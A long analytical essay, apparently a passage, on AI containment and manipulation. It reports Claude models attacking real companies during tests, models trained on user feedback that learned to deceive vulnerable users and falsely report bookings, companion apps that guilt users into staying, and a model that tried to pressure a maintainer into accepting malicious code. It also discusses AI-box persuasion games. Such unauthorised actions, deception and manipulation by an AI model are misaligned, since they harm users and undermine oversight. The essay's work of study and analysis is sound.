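The press quickly described these incidents as rebellions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* said OpenAI's agents "went rogue". Many security specialists thought the incidents were more ordinary. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face intrusion more of a containment story than an attacker story, and thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's incidents. On this view, long-established security practices would have prevented the damage. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* objected to the word "escape" because Claude had not copied itself elsewhere or deliberately fled Anthropic's control.

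Anthropic took this position in July. It called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models there was no internet access and they had, arguably reasonably, assumed that real systems were simulated. It thought a prompt stating which systems the models were allowed to access would probably have prevented the problem.

Six weeks later Anthropic changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and had taken the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that they were staged. When Anthropic then showed the same model individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task, the model was much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

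Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with the evidence changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly.

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed, partly because it could reach the target from the test network. It went ahead much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might well have helped. The research model carried on in most reruns, which makes its original decision to stop less encouraging than it looked in July.

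Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK institute rebuilt the test as a simulation and reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

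The best evidence that the model matters comes from Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, which tested different models with the same engineering. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

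Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, and it has since cut web access in its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Fixing either the poor engineering or the model's reckless behavior would probably have prevented most of the damage.

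Blaming incidents on engineering mistakes is a poor argument for connecting AI systems more freely. Anthropic employs specialists in this problem, yet the first of its four incidents happened in January and it did not discover the misconfiguration until July. Ordinary businesses that connect agents to their email and customer records will make similar mistakes, and few will read the transcripts afterwards.

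## The argument against teaching AI systems to manipulate people

People maintain the other two restrictions, so the rule against teaching AI systems to manipulate people would help protect both. It would also protect ordinary users, who can lose money, health or friends to manipulation.

### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through any form of communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness. Deception means leading someone to believe something false, either by lying or by making true statements that leave out the important part. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make things worse for them if they refuse. It need not bypass their reasoning, since handing a wallet to an armed robber is usually a reasoned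 decision.

These definitions do not require intent. We usually consider intent when judging whether a person has manipulated someone. Applying that test to an AI system would require settling whether it has intentions at all, which philosophers dispute, and a manipulated user is no better off if the system has none.

Some ordinary messages are hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. A health service might truthfully tell smokers that smoking kills up to half of those who never quit. The message is frightening, but the fear is in proportion to the danger, so this is fair persuasion. A video about a vaccine side effect that affects one person in a million could also be true in every detail, but if it dwells on a patient's suffering and leaves out the odds, it manipulates viewers by making them more afraid than the facts justify.

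A companion app is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. If a user types "goodnight" and the app replies that it will be lonely and begs them to stay, most people would call that manipulation. The reply uses guilt to try to change the user's mind about leaving, and the loneliness is probably fictional. A human friend could send the same message and mean it, though a friend who did so every night would be manipulative too.

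Flattery is harder to judge because people often enjoy it and recognize it as flattery. Praise for a clumsy birthday poem does no harm, but someone who takes the same praise for a business plan as an honest assessment can lose their savings. The harm depends on whether the user is relying on the reply, which an AI system often has no way to determine.

An argument tailored to one person's fears can also be legitimate or manipulative. A doctor who knows that a patient dreads hospitals may point out that treatment now makes a hospital stay less likely. The doctor chose this reason because the patient cares about it, but it is a real reason to get treated. An insurance chatbot that learns that a customer's father died in a fire, and then keeps mentioning fires, is using grief to sell a policy, even though the customer doesn't need it any more than the neighbours do.

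One rule of thumb is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person understood exactly how it worked. The doctor could explain the choice of argument without making it less persuasive, whereas the insurance company would probably rather not explain its own. The test is imperfect because some tricks, such as a countdown clock on a sales page, work even on people who understand them.

### The argument and its premises

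The argument for the rule is short:

1. People hold the access that a restricted system lacks.
2. A system that models people well can influence them.
3. So skill at manipulation can undo every other restriction.

People nearly always hold the access that an AI system lacks. Even if a translation system runs on a hospital computer with no network, staff could plug in a cable. But people can only hand over access they have, so the danger of manipulation depends on how much one person can do alone.

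A system models people when it has an internal picture of what they believe and want, and uses it to predict what they will do. A good model of someone helps in influencing them, but it may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that language models can persuade people without working out what those people know and want and planning around it. Spam has always worked this way, by sending the same message to huge numbers of strangers. If this is right, the second premise is true but misleading, because a developer could keep a system from modelling people well and the system could still be persuasive.

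An AI's influence can also weaken over time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the best models were more persuasive than people paid for persuading others, but that people complied less over repeated interactions once the AI's unreliability became apparent. An engineer who guards a system for months has more chance to notice that unreliability than a stranger who talks to it once.

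The word "every" makes the conclusion too strong, because persuasion cannot restore a deleted file or open a lock that nobody has the key to. But most restrictions on AI systems are settings that an authorised person can change in a few minutes, so the conclusion is hard to deny if "every" is replaced with "most".

### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought developers could keep a powerful AI on a sealed computer and talk to it by text until they were convinced it was safe. When he replied that the AI would persuade them to let it out, they said they could not imagine anything that would change their minds. To try to settle the question, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 if he failed to persuade them.

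He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean, this time for $20, in July. Both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards:

- The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words does not count.
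- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character.
- The AI player decides how any test inside the game turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both treat it as real.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI and may not consult anyone else.
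- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering to bet thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, and then stopped.

Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to Bloom and Multicore, Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. Bloom and Multicore also report that both men won many but not all of their games, without giving a separate count of Corwin's wins.

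These games show that one person, using only text, can sometimes talk another into doing something they had firmly resolved not to do. In a 2002 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky said the point was to show that people who could not imagine being persuaded were wrong. The games are nearly useless for estimating how often gatekeepers give in. Even if his opponents had been a random sample, three wins against five of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

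The secrecy is a bigger problem than the numbers. Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts because he expected readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought they would find it harder to reason their way to feeling safe if they didn't know what had happened. This may be a good way to unsettle people, but it prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would also persuade the keeper of a real AI system, or from using the games to design better defences. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

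The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy was to accept only people who really advocated boxing and who said that no AI could persuade them, which should have made his task harder. But people who volunteer for a two-hour game like this are probably unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its end. Corwin's method avoids some of this self-selection. A later game, described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, had a different weakness, since the gatekeeper lived with the other player and had no money at stake.

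Using a human to play the AI distorts the result in both directions. A system far more capable than Yudkowsky might persuade people he could not. But releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, so a gatekeeper in the game has much less reason to hold out than a real one. The later games are weak evidence that stakes matter, though three games are too few to establish this. Yudkowsky lost two of them, and the gatekeeper who released him said he had set out to be indifferent to the money.

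*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* objects that prison guards seldom let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. This is a fair reason to doubt that the games resemble real custody. Guards have colleagues, follow procedures and can be punished, and the game removes all of this by giving one person sole authority. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a gaming forum, Byzantine Laser proposed giving control of an AI system's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it.

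Arithmetic supports that proposal. If a system could persuade each keeper one time in ten, and three keepers all had to agree, it would succeed one time in a thousand. This assumes that the keepers' weaknesses are independent, which they may not be, because one good argument can win over a whole committee. Repeated attempts help the system. With a 1% chance of success in each conversation, it would succeed at least once in 100 independent conversations about 63% of the time.

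### Building AI without models of people

If knowledge of people makes manipulation easier, developers could try to build systems that have as little of it as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the fullest case for this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean anything in an AI system that represents what people want, what they approve of or how they think. Most safety researchers were working on systems that learn human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted them to put more effort into systems without human models, but did not ask for a ban.

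The main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system understands people. A very capable system might design a transit network for a new city, and human inspectors might find the plans convincing. If the system knows a great deal about transport and nothing about people, the plans probably look good because they are good. If it also knows what inspectors like to see, the plans may look good only because of that knowledge.

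Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and good designs always pass inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, the chance that a design which has passed is good is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose the system has learned what pleases inspectors, so that eight bad designs in ten pass. The chance falls to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

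Passing the inspection is now almost worthless as evidence, since half the designs were good to begin with. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying old exam papers instead of the subject, so that the higher their mark, the less it shows about how well they know the material.

Leaving out human models does not fully remove the problem. If developers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until inspectors approve, they may select a system that fools inspectors even though it has no model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers step in, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

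They also worry that a bug in a system built around human preferences could produce precisely what is bad for us, whereas a bug in a system with no information about people would probably produce useless or random behaviour. Their toy example is a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. That would be much worse if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly write that modelling people is "very close" to manipulating them in the space of possible designs. A system that can predict which errors its overseers will miss needs only a small change to exploit those errors. They also raise more speculative concerns, including that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

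The most obvious objection is that helping people requires understanding them, as Russell assumes in his work on preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant largely concede this. They accept that it is unclear how to use a system without human models well, because someone would first have to turn a vague human wish into an exact task, and exact instructions usually leave out something we care about. Even a transit network is for passengers, so a full description of the task will include some information about them.

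Another objection is that developers now train language models on human writing, which is full of information about how people think. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant could still suggest training systems in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video.

A developer who wanted to keep an AI system ignorant of people would also have to give up some human oversight. Many safety methods have people examine a system's reasoning as well as its results, and the system learns about these people from their comments. Researchers who are optimistic about human oversight therefore think this is a bad trade, while those who doubt that overseers could spot manipulation are more inclined to accept it.

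Both groups can agree on a more modest policy of preferring tasks that need little knowledge of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful and doesn't need information about what its users find convincing, as a marketing system would. Withholding knowledge of psychology from chatbots looks hopeless, but the argument about inspections still applies to them in another form, because developers routinely train them on what people approve of.

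### How training can produce manipulation by accident

A developer can end up with a manipulative system without teaching it any psychology and without anyone wanting that result. It can happen like this:

1. A model gives varied replies to its users. Some happen to be a little more flattering or misleading than others.
2. Users rate the replies, for example with a thumbs up or down, or the company records how long they keep chatting.
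3. Training makes the model more likely to produce replies like those that scored well.
4. A reply can score well because it helped the user or because it only seemed to. The score is the same in both cases.
5. The company releases the new version, collects more scores and trains again.

A small advantage can grow quickly under these conditions. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its replies, and users approve of 60% of flattering replies but only 50% of frank ones. If each round of training increases each style in proportion to its approval, the ratio of flattering to frank replies rises by a fifth every round. After 17 rounds, most replies are flattering. Real training is messier, but the direction is the same, and the shift can happen without anyone at the company wanting or noticing it.

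Russell's complaint that social media algorithms change users to make their clicks more predictable describes the same process, with clicks as the score. Language models have more ways to influence users, since they can produce any text for any user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models optimized for user feedback learn to manipulate users.

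They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more replies like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones. They built four kinds of conversation in which the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour:

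| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
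| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

One would expect a model to become harmful when every user rewards harm. The more worrying experiment made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. In a service with 100 million users, 2% is two million people, and a company that looked only at average behaviour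 would miss the harm to them.

Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, making the model look safer than it was.

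Williams and colleagues had more success when another AI model screened out harmful conversations before training, but the trained model sometimes learned a different harmful behavior instead. In the booking conversations, it stopped inventing successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all. Users may never realize that a chatbot wrongly talked them out of a trip, whereas they will eventually discover that a ticket is missing.

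The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers called this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate, but it suggests that an overseer who reads the reasoning might be reassured by it.

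The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose the simulated users' tastes, and they admit that the advice conversations were unrealistic. They showed that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit vulnerable users if such users exist and reward the wrong replies. They cite another 2024 study as evidence that the effect is not confined to simulations. In that study, training on human ratings made models better at misleading the real people who evaluated them.

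### Flattery and companion chatbots since 2025

A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had generally looked good, and users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

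This supports the account of how manipulation can arise, but the ratings were only one of several changes, so they may not have been the whole cause. The result was also crude flattery, which the public noticed at once, rather than the selective kind that appeared in the simulations. Selective flattery in a product would be much less likely to make the news.

Real users seem to reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reinforce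 the flattery that made users less willing to repair their relationships.

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the apps answered roughly two in five with an emotional tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The study does not establish where the tactics came from. Training could have produced them, a designer could have asked for them, or a model could have copied them from fiction.

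People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. Training a chatbot on minutes per conversation would therefore reinforce these tactics, while training it on whether users were still using the app a year later might well eliminate them.

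## Experiments on AI persuasion and the limits placed on it

AI systems' ability to change people's minds matters if people are the weak point in the other restrictions. Researchers have measured this ability in experiments with more than 100,000 people. Nearly all of these experiments concern opinions on policies, candidates or conspiracy theories, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether someone guarding an AI system would let it out.

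### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed one of 707 issues with a language model for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

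Across its versions, the experiment moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see which changes increased the effect.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 3.5 points |
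| Selecting the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used its predictions to select replies. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It improved commercial models much less, and training models to imitate successful conversations produced no measurable gain.

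Personal information and psychological techniques both made surprisingly little difference. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, several based on theories of persuasion. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing draws people out with sympathetic questions.

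This is a problem for the rule that Tegmark attributes to Russell. Keeping Kahneman's book from these models would probably have made them only slightly less persuasive, because their advantage came from having a lot to say about housing or immigration. A developer can't withhold that kind of knowledge without making the model useless. But the experiment mostly tested respectable techniques, so it is weaker evidence about threats, guilt or deceit.

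The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all conversations, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and 78% when they gave it other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

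### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

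| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They did not improve significantly. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

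The gap did close when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human reply length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and tied with the coached debaters.

This suggests that anyone questioning an AI system they do not trust could take an easy precaution by making its answers short and slow. This would protect them only partly, since the system would still be as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. They would also have to check its claims independently, because participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

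The last experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants would give to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with Claude increased it by about 21 pence. Donations are better evidence than ratings on a scale, but people may guard their savings, or their employer's passwords, more carefully than a £1 bonus.

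### What a shift of ten points means

A ten-point rise in average support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, may mean that everyone became slightly more supportive or that a few people changed their minds completely. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. Some of those who switched had probably started close to the middle, where a small shift is enough to change sides.

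Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 study again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect kept fading at the first month's rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months. Most of it therefore seems to disappear early while a small part lasts, though the two studies used different models and issues.

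The fading of persuasive effects matters a great deal to a political campaign that starts months before the vote, but much less to AI containment, because a guard who is convinced for ten minutes can do something permanent. In a harmless example from the donation experiment, participants who had talked to Claude were no more generous than anyone else four and a half months later, but they had already given the money.

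### Persuasion outside the paid conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

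Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions are spread, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the open conversation moved the average person past about 64% of people who had not had it, while the covert campaign moved the average person past only about 51%.

On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Those figures refer to shares of people, so they are not comparable with the ten-point shifts on a 0-to-100 scale.

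The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to raise the subject, and most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

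AI looks more persuasive when compared with advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In an earlier study of real elections, described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain noted that the participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and that the study didn't measure how they actually voted.

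There is little sign so far of such effects in real politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a technology this powerful, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have had visible effects by now. This is a reasonable challenge to alarming forecasts, but the cause of a one- or two-point shift in an election would be hard to identify. Campaigns are also only starting to use the technology. In October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

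Better field evidence will be hard to get because a realistic test involves persuading people who have not agreed to it. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses comments from one such attempt, in which researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum and stopped after an ethical backlash.

### Tests of manipulation

Most of this research concerns persuasion in general, but Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at manipulation. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an imaginary investment or an invented food supplement. A control group read cards that favoured one side, while everyone else discussed the subject with Gemini, which had a hidden goal.

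In half of those conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, another AI model found such techniques in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The second figure suggests that a model with a goal will sometimes use these techniques without being asked.

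The techniques helped less than one might expect:

- On public policy, both versions changed minds more often than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other.
- On investment, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already held. It was no better at reversing them, or at getting people to stake their bonus.
- On health, only the manipulative version reversed people's preferences more often than the cards. Neither version made people significantly more willing to pay for the supplement.

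Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not reliably predict how well it influences people. Counting guilt trips in transcripts is therefore a useful measure of a model's conduct, but not a reliable measure of its danger. Results from India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that passes a test in Britain might do worse in India.

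Ethics limit what this kind of study can show. The researchers could not cause real harm, so participants risked at most a small bonus on products that did not exist.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy than after hearing the case against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

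That last result seems to conflict with the finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones, but the topics differ. A dispute about housing policy has plenty of facts on both sides, while someone defending a false theory soon runs out of them. A rule that an AI system must tell the truth would therefore protect people from believing nonsense. It would not protect them from a one-sided case on a debatable question, and whether to give an AI system more access is usually debatable.

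Warning people may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more. A label saying only that it was an AI made little difference. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable benefit from a similar warning when an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Perhaps suspicious people discount one-sided opinions more easily than solid evidence. When the researchers barred that AI from using facts, it reduced belief in the theories by only 3.8 points.

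### Whether people are the weak channel

These results support part of the argument for the manipulation rule. AI systems can influence strangers, including sensible adults, by text better than skilled people can, and they can do it with millions of people at once.

But a participant loses nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about rail fares. A real guard has much more reason to hold out, and knows who they are talking to. Unlike participants, voters aren't paid to read what a chatbot writes. For an employee who approves an AI agent's requests, the danger may have little to do with argument, because a tired person who has approved 99 sensible requests may not read the next one.

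Other differences favour the AI. A guarded system could talk to the same person for months, learn what they care about and choose when to try to persuade them. None of the experiments tested the effect of such a long relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that people respond differently to someone they know and trust. The experiments also report average effects, whereas a company has to worry about its most persuadable employee with access.

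In the most relevant case, a model in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes this as social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving access. A single case cannot show how often such attempts would succeed, but it shows that a model may try social engineering without being told to.

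Researchers could fairly easily run a better test by paying people to keep something locked for several weeks, with a large bonus for success, while an AI system tries to talk them into opening it. This would be much closer to Yudkowsky's games, and it would have a proper sample and published transcripts. None of the experiments above did this, so the premise that people are the weak channel remains plausible but unmeasured in the case that matters most for containment.

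### The European Union's ban

The most important legal limit is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices and has applied since February 2025. It contains two bans on manipulation. The first applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
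3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique, but like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

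The condition of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. A companion app that uses guilt to keep a user talking for another ten minutes does little harm on any one evening. The harm may become significant over a year, but a regulator would then have to show that the app caused it. The list of weaknesses also omits loneliness and grief, which are obvious ones for a companion app to exploit. Akbulut and colleagues used a broader definition in their tests, partly because small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

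The Act's ban on harmful manipulation also mostly does not cover political persuasion. A chatbot that overwhelms voters with factual claims does not obviously impair their ability to decide, even if a fifth of the claims are wrong, and it is hard to identify a significant harm in a changed opinion. Lawmakers have good reasons to be cautious, since a broader ban could easily cover ordinary campaigning. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

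Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, a system can fall under the ban if it picked up manipulative techniques in training. The word "purposefully" in the ban might otherwise seem to excuse a system that learns to manipulate by accident, as in the feedback experiments by Williams and colleagues.

The biggest gap for containment is the EU AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. If an unreleased model persuaded an engineer to give it internet access, Article 5 of the Act would probably not apply. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models partly fills this gap by listing harmful manipulation among the major risks they should assess, but signing the code is voluntary.

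### Company rules and thresholds

AI companies limit manipulation through usage policies for customers and rules for how the model itself should behave. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, bans political campaigning and the use of its services to manipulate or deceive people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, instructs the model not to influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning.

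Rules for the model can work, as in the conspiracy experiments, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracies. Usage policies are weaker, because a company has to notice a violation before it can act, and a persuasive message for a campaign looks much like one for a school essay. Neither is effective against people who run a free model on their own computer. The Llama result shows that such a model can be about as persuasive as a commercial one from the previous year.

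Some developers have also written frameworks listing which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and notes that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary.

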